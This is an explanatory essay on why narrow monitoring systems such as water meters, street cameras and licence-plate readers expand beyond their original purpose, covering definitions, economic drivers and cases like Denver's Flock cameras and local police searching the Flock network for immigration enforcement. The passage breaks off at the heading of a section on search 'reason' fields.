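# Why narrow monitoring systems broaden: the institutional and economic drivers of function creep

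## What function creep is and how it can be recognised

Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a monitoring system's use beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Researchers in surveillance, technology and law often apply the term to data-collecting systems such as police databases, workplace cameras and health records.

Suppose a town fits every house with a water meter that sends in a reading each hour. The council tells residents that the meters are there to find leaks, and few people object. Two years later the housing office realises that an empty house uses no water, and asks for the readings to find unoccupied homes, whose owners owe a higher tax. A year after that the benefits office asks for them too, so that it can check on claimants who say they live alone, because water use gives a fair idea of how many people live at an address. The town has installed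 no new devices and the meters still find leaks, but it can now also use them to check on households, a use it never proposed to residents.

Function creep can also occur in systems that track objects. For example, the US controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Any scheme for checking where exported chips have gone could later be used for other purposes.

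### Koops's definition

Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" to criticise some development, but that none had analysed the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

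A system's proper activity is what the system is for, which is narrower than everything it could be used to do. *Function creep*, an entry on a Utrecht digital ethics site, illustrates this with a hammer, whose function is to hit nails. A person can also crush a skull with a hammer, but crushing skulls is not part of its function. Function creep occurs when a further use does become part of what the system is for. In the town, the housing office's check starts as a favour from one department to another and becomes a yearly routine that staff depend on.

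"Transformative" means that the system changes in kind. Koops claims that function creep looks like linear change but is non-linear. Fitting meters in another district or finding leaks a day sooner extends or improves the town's existing system, but using the meters to learn who lives where turns it into a different kind of system, even though that step looks like one more use of the same readings.

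"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", so people may know about the change without noticing how much it alters the system. Koops's own summary of the paper, in the announcement of Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, supports this reading, since part of the concern it describes is that people insufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative and so do not discuss it. Even if the council had minuted the housing office's request and published the minutes, the case would still fit, provided everyone involved treated the request as routine paperwork.

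*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops more narrowly, taking function creep to be a system's expansion beyond its original mandate without an explicit decision. (A mandate is the legal authority that sets who may monitor what, and for which purpose.) That reading seems too narrow, because data seldom moves between two offices without a signed agreement, and a definition that excluded every such agreement would also exclude the town.

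The word "therewith" in the definition means that "contestable" follows from the rest. If a system has turned into another kind of system and nobody has discussed the change in those terms, people have grounds to dispute it. They may still lose the dispute, since the definition leaves open whether the new use is a bad one.

### Why the term is an accusation

The firm that sold the meters would probably describe the same events as innovation. Koops points out that "function creep" is pejorative, and that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. These words describe how a change arrives and leave open how much good or harm the new use does. Inventors usually advertise what is new about a product, but in function creep the novelty goes unacknowledged, and Koops distinguishes the two on this basis. Someone who uses the term in a debate is therefore claiming that an apparently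 small extension is a change of kind, and demanding the discussion it has not had.

Some researchers define function creep neutrally. In *It all happened so slowly*, a study of forensic DNA databases, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) take it to mean changes in the use of a technology, especially additions to it. With this definition, a historian can trace how a database grew without first deciding whether anyone did wrong. But it also covers a lot of ordinary development, such as a text message that warns a resident of a burst pipe, which few people would think needed a public debate.

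People use "function creep" as a criticism, so the term's appearance in an argument is weak evidence that a system has expanded. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a scoping review of writing on the COVID-19 pandemic, counted thirty authors who warned of function creep or of "mission creep", the expansion of a project or intervention beyond its original aim, particularly when it outlasts the crisis that prompted it. The reviewers found these discussions largely speculative. The thirty authors cited surveillance after earlier emergencies, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reasoned about what might come next. Such precedents are a sensible basis for expecting function creep, but they do not show that it occurred in the pandemic systems.

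Another criticism of the term "function creep" comes from Arif Kornweitz, who argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that companies build algorithmic systems to be adaptable, so changes of use are normal. Calling them exceptions, he argues, implies that designers have more control than they do. For example, a system may be built to regulate workers' access to company grounds, and the employer may later use it to record attendance, or to check during a pandemic that staff wear masks and keep their distance. Kornweitz also asks who decides a system's purpose in the first place, since the answer usually reflects the interests of whoever is dominant.

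Kornweitz is probably right that repurposing is common, but this barely weakens Koops's definition, which does not require creep to be rare, since even frequent changes can go undiscussed. The point about purpose is harder to answer. An observer can recognise creep only by comparing what a system does with an earlier statement of its purpose, and the people who write that statement can make it as broad as they like. If the council had announced that the meters were for "better management of the town's housing", it could have cited that announcement to justify everything it later did.

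European data protection law tries to prevent function creep through purpose limitation, which bars those who collect personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The General Data Protection Regulation requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. As Kornweitz notes, it is often unclear which later purposes are incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the rule on grounds of national security. The rule still helps observers recognise function creep, because it requires the collector to record a purpose with which later uses can be compared.

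Kornweitz's main case shows that a monitoring system can cause fear even if no one ever widens it, a harm that Koops's definition leaves out. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, keeps biometric data on people who receive aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. According to the agency, Palantir had no access to the personal data. No function had changed, so this was not function creep in Koops's sense, but the prospect of a new use was enough to frighten the workers.

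### Depth, width and safeguards

Koops explains what sort of change to look for. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) is a more practical guide to where to look. It draws on several decades of Swedish surveillance laws to distinguish three directions in which surveillance grows.

Depth is how much the system shows about each subject. If the town's meters report every minute instead of every hour, the readings begin to show when people get up, when they go to bed and when they are away. Naarttijärvi attributes growth in depth largely to changes in the underlying technology. His example is telephone metadata, which records details of a communication but not its content. In the 1960s this meant the numbers that someone called from a landline. It can now include the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone, yet legislators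 kept using almost the same assessment of how sensitive metadata was. Because the wording of a mandate can stay the same while depth grows, an observer has to check technical documents for how often the system takes a reading, what it stores about each subject and what software analysts run on the results.

Width is the range of people, groups or phenomena that the system covers. The width of the town's metering system grew when the meters were first used to find empty homes, and again when the benefits office began using them. Most discussion of function creep is about width. Changes in width also tend to be the easiest to trace, because they leave records such as an amended list of purposes, a data-sharing agreement or a batch of new user accounts. It is harder to judge whether a newly listed purpose extends an existing one or is different in kind.

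Safeguards are the rules that protect the people being monitored from abuse of the system. The council might promise to delete each household's readings after a month, then extend the period to a year when its engineers report that slow leaks take longer than a month to show up. The meters would still be for finding leaks. Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback, in which a system's protections weaken while its stated purpose stays the same, and he distinguishes it from function creep for that reason. In the cases he describes, legislators accept a power because it is strictly limited, and some years later the government argues that those limits prevent it from working. He adds that the changes are often intricate and legalistic, so the public takes less interest in them.

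An observer can detect a rollback by comparing successive versions of the rules for how much suspicion an official needs, who has to approve a search and what the recipients may do with the result. An official evaluation that describes a safeguard as the obstacle is an early sign of one.

Under this scheme, only a gain in width is function creep proper. The other two directions still matter because they change what a later widening would yield. A year of readings taken every minute would be far more useful to the benefits office than a month of hourly ones. None of the three directions captures well the "drift" that *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* describes, in which a system keeps its overall role but performs it differently, with a clear shift towards one orientation. A benefits system might keep its official purpose but come to spend more of its effort on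 controlling claimants than on supporting them. The paper's method for detecting drift, comparing the system's profile at successive points in time, would also work for depth.

### Misuse and open decisions

A clerk at the water department looks up his former wife's readings to see whether someone has moved in with her. This is a secondary use, meaning a use of data for something other than the purpose it was collected for, but it is not function creep. The council does not consider this a purpose of the meters, the clerk conceals what he is doing, and the remedy is to discipline him. In function creep, the people involved usually believe they are doing their jobs. The distinction can blur if supervisors knowingly let improper searches pass, because the practice may become normal after a few years. One way to tell such misuse from function creep is to ask whether the organisation would defend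 the use if it became known.

Openly deciding to build something new is also different from function creep. A national parliament might debate a register of who lives at each address, vote for it, and give it its own budget and safeguards. Opponents could reasonably think this worse than anything the town did, but parliament would have discussed and voted on the register's purpose, which does not happen with function creep.

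A law authorising an expansion does not always settle whether it is function creep. In the United States, prescription drug monitoring programmes began as databases to help the people who prescribe medicines. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how the programmes then gained connections to pharmacy boards across the country, state laws explicitly opened them to the police, and many now operate as databases for criminal investigation. The paper treats this as function creep, which it defines as expansion through incremental redefinition of permissible use. On Koops's definition, the answer could differ from state to state. Police access would be creep where lawmakers passed it as a technical amendment, but not where they openly debated whether a medical record should become a police record. Naarttijärvi is similarly willing to call the Swedish laws function creep because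 the expansion came in steps.

An organisation can therefore end function creep without giving up the new use. According to Kornweitz, Koops advises those responsible for a system to assess regularly how it functions and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has occurred, they should argue why the change fits the system's purpose and, where necessary, make it more acceptable. The council could explain the housing office's checks to the residents, hear their views and limit the checks, which might well continue.

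### Five drivers

A driver is a motive, an opportunity or a missing safeguard that makes function creep more likely. In the town, the housing office had a motive because it wanted the tax revenue, and an opportunity because the readings were already in a database. A possible safeguard was missing because nobody told the residents about the request. The five explanations that recur in accounts of function creep fall into the same three categories.

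Two of them concern motives:

- **Investment that seeks new uses:** once a government has paid for a system, its officials and suppliers look for further uses that would justify the spending or add to it.
- **Agencies that widen their missions:** an agency takes on new tasks and brings the systems it already runs to bear on them.

Two concern opportunities:

- **Data that is cheap to query:** when a system has already collected and stored its data, one more search for a new purpose costs very little.
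- **Adjacent threats that invite extension:** a danger that resembles the original one gives officials an occasion to extend the system, and the existing mandate gives them a precedent.

The last concerns a missing brake:

- **Weak public visibility:** if the public, the courts and legislators cannot see how officials use a system, they are in no position to object when the use widens.

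## Money already spent, and suppliers who want more uses

Suppose the town's water meters cost $1,000,000 to buy and install, and finding leaks with them would save the town $600,000 over their lifetime. If the council used them only to find leaks, it would lose $400,000 and should not buy them. But if the housing office also used the readings to find empty homes, that would bring in $500,000 of tax for an extra $20,000 in software and staff time. Together the two uses are worth $1,100,000 and cost $1,020,000, so the meters are worth buying even though neither use alone would cover their cost.

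The $1,000,000 is a fixed cost, because the council pays the same amount however many uses it finds for the meters. The $20,000 is a marginal cost, the extra cost of one more use. Economists use the term "economies of scope" for the savings from using one system, such as these meters, for several purposes instead of building a separate system for each.

Once the meters are in the ground, the $1,000,000 spent on them is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. The council should ignore it and ask only whether a new use is worth more than the extra $20,000. If the benefits office's check on claimants would save $30,000, the check is worth adding, even though that saving alone would not have justified buying the meters.

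This is the strongest argument that investment drives function creep. It holds even when everyone involved is careful and honest, and it applies to any system that is expensive to build and cheap to extend. The council can also misjudge the check, because the $20,000 covers only the council's own costs and not the claimants' loss of privacy. If that loss amounts to $50,000, the council would still approve the check even though it makes the town as a whole worse off.

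It is also unclear why the council in this example bought the meters if finding leaks would not pay for them. It may have overestimated the savings, some officials may have expected the tax check and kept quiet about it, or somebody else may have paid.

### Rational reuse and the sunk-cost fallacy

A council acts rationally if it reuses its meters only when a new use is worth more than its extra cost. It commits the sunk-cost fallacy if it treats the million dollars already spent as a reason to approve a new use. Suppose the benefits check would cost $20,000 and save only $5,000. If the council approves it because the leak savings have been disappointing and councillors want to show residents that the meters were a good purchase, the town loses another $15,000.

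Rational reuse and reuse driven by money already spent look alike from the outside, since in both cases officials add a use to an old system and talk about getting value from an investment. The most direct evidence would be the estimates officials had when they decided. A written comparison of benefits with extra costs suggests rational reuse, particularly if the same officials have rejected uses that failed the comparison.

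It would also help to compare a town that borrowed money for its meters with a neighbour that received identical ones as a gift. If reuse is rational, both towns should adopt the same uses. If the sunk cost fallacy drives it, the town that paid should adopt more. Elections offer a similar test, because new councillors have no past purchase to defend.

Justifying old spending can be bad for the town but sensible for the official who approved it, whose reputation or next budget may depend on the system looking useful. This motive may be more common than a plain error of reasoning, and it would be harder to correct, since the official may already know that past spending shouldn't affect the decision.

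### Volokh's street cameras

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, applied a similar cost calculation to voting. He describes a "cost-lowering slippery slope", in which one decision makes a later one cheaper to carry out and therefore more likely to pass.

In Volokh's example, a city considers putting video cameras on street lamps to deter and solve street crime. It would record over the tapes every day and would not use face recognition. Later, someone proposes adding face recognition and keeping the recordings permanently. Volokh assumes that 30% of the people who like each idea in principle would vote against it if they had to pay for the cameras. He also assumes that the later proposal costs nothing once the cameras are up.

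| View of the public | Share | Votes for cameras, at full cost | Votes for face recognition, once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras at all | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras, but no face recognition or archive | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition and an archive | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| **Total in favour** | 100% | **56%** | **60%** |

Both proposals pass without anyone changing their mind about privacy. If the city had proposed everything at the start, only 42% would have voted for it, assuming that people who dislike face recognition would have rejected a package containing it. The 14% who wanted only simple cameras provided the votes needed to approve them, and they end up with a system they oppose. Volokh notes that they could be protected by a constitutional barrier to face recognition or by deliberately buying cameras that are incompatible with it.

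Volokh argues that an early decision can make later ones easier by providing information, experience and legal power, as well as equipment. The police can use a register of gun owners, for example, to identify which homes to search if the government later bans guns, and the register may also give them the legal grounds to search. Volokh cites the privacy scholar Peter Swire, who observed in 1999 that further uses of a database can become worth their cost once the database has been paid for. Swire's example was the US Social Security number, which the government introduced with an assurance that it would not become a national identity number and then put to many other uses.

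Volokh invented the voting figures to show that such a slippery slope is possible. He used hypothetical examples partly because, as he concedes, it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. In his example, 60% of the public wanted face recognition from the start, so the price of the cameras had been keeping a majority from getting what it wanted. Someone who objects to the outcome needs a reason why that majority should not get it.

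The example also includes a public vote at each step, but many real expansions happen without one. A department may be able to fund a $20,000 new use from its existing budget without going to the council. Low costs can therefore encourage function creep even where most voters would oppose it.

### Counterterrorism grants and stolen cars

If a grant covers the full price of the street cameras, nobody has a financial reason to vote against them, and support in Volokh's example rises from 56% to 80%. The town could likewise accept free water meters just to find leaks. Grants thus let a local government acquire a system it would not have thought worth buying and, from the first day, weigh further uses against only their marginal cost.

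The US Department of Homeland Security has run a large programme of this kind since 2003, the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which helps cities prevent and respond to terrorism. It had awarded more than $7 billion by 2012, when Senator Tom Coburn's *Safety at Any Price* criticised how cities had spent the money. According to the report, an urban area in California had bought a $6.2 million system of licence plate readers, cameras that record passing number plates with the time and place, usually in a searchable database. The area could not explain how the system had helped to prevent or investigate terrorist attacks. Police had used it to find stolen cars and vehicles with excessive traffic violations.

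Coburn took this finding from a February 2011 audit by the department's inspector general, which covered California's management of grants from fiscal years 2006 to 2008. According to Coburn, the auditors did not treat the search for stolen cars as an abuse, and suggested that the number of cars recovered could be one measure of the system's contribution. They noted that neither the state nor the urban area had set up any such measure.

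The case is good evidence that counterterrorism money can pay for everyday policing. It is weaker evidence of function creep, because the police may have intended to look for stolen cars from the start. If so, the grant's purpose was stretched to cover the cameras, but the cameras' use never widened.

Coburn's interviews help explain why this happens. The department's emergency management agency announced the size of each award before reviewing how the city would spend it. At one of the urban areas with the largest awards, senior officials warned staff never to "leave a dime on the table", because returning money might suggest that the area did not need it. Officials in Oklahoma told colleagues to write their justifications broadly enough to cover anything that might need funding. Broad justifications also make function creep harder to recognise later. But in Litchfield, Connecticut, a group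 of local officials argued against using the grants for plate readers, which they said had nothing to do with emergency management.

Funders can attach conditions to their grants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained records of road-safety grants for plate readers and described them in *U.S. Department of Transportation Funding License Plate Readers, Documents Reveal*. In 2012 the federal road-safety agency gave Vermont $78,467 towards three readers, on condition that the state used the money only for highway safety and kept records that an auditor could check. The agency would pay no more than 75% of the cost. A cap like this allows for other uses from the start and leaves someone else to pay for them. The ACLU doubted that the record-keeping would make police follow the condition.

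Nobody seems to know how much the federal government has spent on plate readers in total. The ACLU's *State secrecy and opaque funding programs cloud public's understanding of federal grants* reports that when the group asked, the Justice Department's statistics bureau said it probably could not give a complete figure for its own grants.

The funders may have their own reasons to tolerate broad use. Privacy SOS's *On surveillance tech grants for police*, published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, argues that federal agencies pay for local cameras and in return gain access to far more data than their own agents could collect. This access plausibly benefits the funders, but gaining it later does not show that they made the grants to get it.

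### Free trials, subscriptions and product suites

Suppliers profit when a customer keeps a system and buys more to go with it, so they have reason to make it cheap to start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against police surveillance, describes several ways they do this. Police departments can often try out equipment without the approval they would need to buy it, and frequently without rules on its use. Suppliers also help customers find grants. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers and drones, has a programme with the policy-writing firm Lexipol that helps police identify grants and tailor their applications. The ACLU found an earlier example from 2012, when an employee of a plate reader manufacturer emailed Florida's motor vehicle department to point out that federal road-safety money was available.

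Sumner, a city in Washington state, used a $50,000 grant to pay for the first year of a Flock system, including installation and maintenance. According to EFF, the city then owes roughly $39,000 a year. After five years, Sumner would have spent about $156,000 of its own money, about three times the grant.

Unlike the million dollars spent on the water meters, the yearly fee is not a sunk cost until the city pays it, so a subscription gives officials a regular opportunity to stop. It also gives them a regular reason to show that the system is useful, for example by finding more uses for it. The supplier can limit the opportunity to stop through the contract. A Flock contract with the City of Everett, also in Washington, set a price of $50,000 at signing and $450,000 a year after the first year. The city could leave without penalty during an opt-out period, but after that it generally had to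 pay for the rest of the term.

Police may depend on the system by the time the fees are due. In July 2026, Cleveland's council voted 9–6 to extend its Flock contract for six months, with added privacy protections. WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026) quotes one councillor as saying, "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark." He is concerned with what the city would lose from now on, so his reasoning is not the sunk-cost fallacy. Such dependence keeps a system running long enough to acquire new uses, but does not by itself add them.

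Suppliers sometimes waive their fees. In Fall River, Massachusetts, ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, cost $90,000 a year and often gave false alarms. The police department decided not to fund it but kept using it when the company offered it for free, EFF reports. The company may have hoped the city would find the money later.

A supplier can also sell a customer several products that work together. It saves money by reusing its sales staff, data storage and relationship with the police, which economists call economies of scope. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, also sells body cameras, plate readers and software that drafts police reports. A police department already storing its body camera footage with Axon may find it easier to buy plate readers from Axon than to run a separate system.

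### Denver's cameras

Denver shows how a supplier can keep a system running for free after elected representatives refuse to pay for it. The city began a pilot with Flock in early 2024 and had 111 plate readers by May 2025. That month the council voted 12–0 against a two-year, $666,000 contract extension. According to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025), the mayor's office had originally supported the extension but asked councillors to reject it, citing new community concerns. The office also said it planned to continue the pilot while a task force looked at the issue.

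Denver's Flock license plate cameras stayed up because the mayor's office extended the contract through October without the council's approval, and then for another five months at no cost (Government Technology, *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers*). The council has to approve any contract over $500,000, so a free extension did not need a vote (Denver7). The mayor's spokesman called it "as much a trial period for Flock as it is for the city" (Colorado Politics, 2025).

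A rule that requires oversight only for expensive systems works poorly for surveillance, because a supplier can provide a system for free without changing what its cameras record.

During the free extension, however, Denver narrowed the system's use. The city cut off more than 80 other law enforcement agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado who had been able to search its data. Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared data with the federal government. Denver is therefore evidence that a monitoring system can outlast a vote against it, but it does not show that a low price widened the system's purpose.

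At the end of the five months, on 31 March 2026, Flock's cameras came down, and the council voted 7–6 to pay Axon $150,000 for 50 plate readers for a year, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Axon already supplied the city's Tasers and body cameras (Colorado Politics, 2026). Councillor Sarah Parady said the council should not repeat its mistake of letting Flock expand without council oversight. The mayor's policy director promised that the number of cameras would not grow during the year.

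404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found that a handful of cities were replacing Flock's cameras with Axon's. This counts against a simple sunk-cost explanation, which would predict that a city keeps the cameras it has already installed. Police in these cities evidently wanted plate readers regardless of the supplier, and officials in Denver credited the readers with reducing car theft.

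### Costly systems that governments abandoned

Governments sometimes abandon expensive systems instead of finding new uses for them. Project Shield in Cook County, Illinois, was a network of cameras in police cars and at fixed sites, meant to send live video to commanders in an emergency. The county spent more than $45 million of federal counterterrorism money on it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Homeland Security Grant Program Funds Awarded for Project Shield* (2011) found that the equipment failed in extreme heat and cold, and that some police could not operate it. Four of the 15 municipalities that the auditors visited had returned all of their vehicle equipment.

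Police told the auditors that they were mainly interested in recording evidence of crimes, which would have been a change from the original purpose. The county could have switched to that use, but it told the federal government in July 2011 that it would stop the project. It removed the cameras from the cars and planned to move the fixed ones to sites chosen through a new risk assessment.

The county had taken a long time to reach that decision. In 2007 it dropped its first contractor, which had already received $23 million. In 2008 it hired another, whose contract grew from $10.9 million to about $23 million. This could be the sunk-cost fallacy, or equally, federal money may still have been available and the county saw little reason to refuse it.

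Illinois also had a plate reader programme funded by road-safety grants, but the state transport department judged it ineffective and soon cancelled it, according to the ACLU. Both cancellations fit the water meter example. If the meters cost $60,000 a year to maintain and all their uses bring in $40,000, the council should switch them off, however much it paid for them. Investment therefore makes new uses likely only when a system works and is cheap to keep running.

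Pflugerville, Texas, is a different case because its plate readers worked. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock, after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data for months. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Natalie Petrovich, 2026) reports that the city manager had already ordered staff to cover the lenses. Each search probably cost the outside agencies very little, but when residents found out about them, the city's police lost the whole system.

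## Data that already exists and is cheap to search

A police officer with access to a licence plate database can find out in about a minute where a car has been over the past month. Before such databases existed, the police could not recover most of those movements, and they had to follow the driver to learn where she went next. One explanation of function creep is that officials always had more uses for surveillance than they could afford, and they took up those uses as the price fell.

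### Surden's structural rights

In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), Harry Surden argued that law provides only part of people's privacy. Much of the rest comes from what he calls structural constraints, which are physical or technological barriers that make some conduct difficult. People build some of these barriers on purpose, such as fences around their land. Others are latent, meaning that they result from the state of technology without anyone designing them. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because onlookers cannot see through it, so legislatures have not needed to ban looking.

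Surden builds on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a person has a right when others have a duty to refrain from doing something to her. If the effort or expense of doing it reliably stops them, she has much the same protection, which Surden calls a structural right. Before the town in the earlier example had water meters, a benefits officer would have had to watch a claimant's house for weeks to learn whether he lived alone. The law did not protect claimants from this check, but it took so much work that they hardly needed legal protection.

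A structural right can disappear without a vote, because a new technology can remove the expense or difficulty that protected it. Since the right was never written into a statute, legislators may not notice until people have already lost it.

Surden recommends that when a barrier to searching falls, policymakers decide openly whether the interest it protected deserves legal protection. He would not replace every barrier with a law, because barriers also block harmless and useful searches, such as a search for a kidnapped child. If an interest does deserve protection, a law can target the unwanted conduct more precisely than the barrier did.

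### The price of following a car

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of one of these barriers. They began with *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the nine justices, reasoned that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He argued that a month of constant monitoring would have taken a large team, so police would have kept it for unusually important investigations. Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani set out to supply them.

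"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" estimates what federal agents would spend to track a car continuously and covertly through a city and its suburbs. Following the driver unnoticed takes five cars with one agent in each. At about $50 an hour per agent and $5 an hour per car, that costs $275 an hour. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. The cheapest option is to get the location from the driver's phone company, for which Sprint charged police a flat $30 a month.

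| Method | Agents on duty throughout | One day | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | 5 | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | 0 | $240 | $240 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | 0 | $30 | $30 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from labour. A beeper is a transmitter hidden in the suspect's car, and two agents still have to drive within a few miles of it day and night. Agents don't have to follow the car once they have fitted a GPS device, so 28 days of tracking cost no more than one. Following the suspect with five cars for 28 days costs 770 times as much.

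The phone company's fee dates from August 2009 and the agents' pay from about 2013. These prices also cover only marginal costs, leaving out the cars, the devices and the time analysts spend studying the results. Leaving out equipment is reasonable, since it is a sunk cost for an agency that already owns it, but leaving out the analysis is harder to defend. Somebody has to read through a month of movements, so tracking a suspect this way always cost more than $30.

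### Which searches become worth making

An officer has reason to make a search when the case is worth more to her than the search costs:

V > m + L

Here V is what the case is worth to the officer or her agency, m is the marginal cost of the search, and L is its legal and political burden, including the work of getting a warrant and the risk of discipline, a lawsuit or a bad newspaper story.

As a hypothetical example, counting only staff time at $50 an hour, a one-minute database search costs about $1. Unlike a pursuit, the search shows only where cameras saw the car, but it also covers the period before the police were interested in the driver.

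| Case | Worth to the officer | Five cars, $184,800 | GPS, $240 | Phone, $30 | Database, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a kidnapper | $500,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a stolen car | $2,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking a job applicant's address | $50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfying curiosity about a neighbour | $5 | No | No | No | Yes |

Minor cases are far more common than kidnappings, so the number of searches can rise very steeply as the cost approaches zero.

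Now suppose that the police need a warrant, which takes two hours of work to get, so L is $100. An agency using five cars would barely notice, because its month of pursuit would cost $184,900 instead of $184,800. But the database search would cost $101 instead of $1, and neither the address check nor the look at the neighbour would be worth making. If legislators later dropped the warrant requirement, little would change for agencies using cars, but officers with the database could search in every case worth between $1 and $101. Removing a safeguard therefore matters much more once searching is cheap. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, warned that when the cost approaches zero, outdated laws will be the only limit left.

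For an officer who breaks the rules, L depends on her chance of getting caught. If an improper search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost her $20,000 in lost pay, the search costs her $20 on average. If writing an uninformative log entry halved the chance of discovery, it would cut that average cost to $10.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts use the Fourth Amendment to restore the protection that high costs once provided. Under their rule of thumb, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it. Tracking a suspect by GPS for 28 days is a violation under this rule, because using a beeper would cost nearly 300 times as much. Using a beeper is not, because following the suspect with five cars would cost only about 2.6 times as much. The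 rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which allowed the police to track beepers on public roads in the 1980s but treated GPS tracking in *Jones* as a search. It also relies on costs that a court can check, whereas Alito relied on what the public expects.

Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their choice of baseline is a more serious weakness, because they compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, such as GPS with beepers. If three generations in a row each cut the cost to a fifth, none would trigger the rule, although together they would make surveillance 125 times cheaper.

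The result also depends on how long the police track someone. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, a GPS device becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, so the rule would not protect a driver whom the police tracked for an afternoon. And cost is an imperfect measure of intrusion. The rule would not cover a "Stingray", which imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones, because two agents have to drive it around at $105 an hour.

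The rule is clearer for systems that track everyone. Bankston and Soltani argue that any technology for mass location tracking would trigger it, because the cost per person approaches zero as more people are tracked. In practice, American police usually search licence plate databases without a warrant.

### Flock's shared search

The main current example is the network run by Flock Safety, which supplied the cameras that Denver and Pflugerville gave up. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, reports that Flock has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States. In Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), the company put the number at over 120,000. The cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month, according to ACLU figures that Common Dreams reported.

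Each Flock camera records the plate, colour and make of every passing car. A police department can search its own records and choose to share them within its state or nationally. Departments that opt in to national lookup can search one another's records. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75% of its police customers had opted in, according to The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars*. A single query can therefore cover tens of thousands of cameras, with almost no extra effort from the officer.

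Police use this network for matters that could never have justified a pursuit. EFF found that the sheriff's office in Jefferson County, Missouri, ran six searches across 2,853 camera networks and gave "employment" as the reason. Other agencies entered "residency", which could refer to several public services. Van Pelt argues in *Disproportionate by Default*, using a collection of 100 million logged searches, that police routinely retrieve 30 days of someone's movements for minor infractions and welfare checks because 30 days is the default setting. He campaigns against the system, but his explanation is plausible because an officer saves no effort by asking for a shorter history.

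### Immigration searches by local police

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has no contract with Flock. Koebler (2025) revealed in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* that ICE gets data from the network by asking local police to search on its behalf. Researchers had obtained a search log from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. Because other departments could search Danville's cameras, the log covered searches by police across the country between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025.

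The log contained millions of searches, and in more than 4,000 of them the officer gave a reason that included an immigration keyword. Some wrote "immigration" or "ICE WARRANT". Dallas police wrote "ICE+ERO", referring to the ICE division that focuses on deportations. Their searches covered 6,674 networks with 77,771 devices.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state trooper described how such a search works. ICE agents phone him about a driver they want to arrest. If they can show him a warrant for the driver's arrest or deportation, he looks up which areas the driver frequents and when, so the agents can plan where to make the stop.

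The figure of 4,000 is an approximate count of immigration searches. Koebler notes that many entries named Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE that also investigates other crimes. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said one of their searches for Homeland Security concerned a retail theft ring. The Missouri highway patrol said a search it had labelled "immigration" followed a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. The count also misses any immigration search for which the officer entered a different reason.

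Illinois is one of the few states that ban the use of plate reader data for immigration enforcement. Danville's police chief said that his department complied with the ban. This may well be true, since the searches in question came from other agencies, most of them in states without such a ban. L therefore varied between agencies, even though they were all searching data from the same cameras. Once a town shares its data nationally, the practical limit on its use is the L of the participating department with the least to lose.

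### The "reason" field

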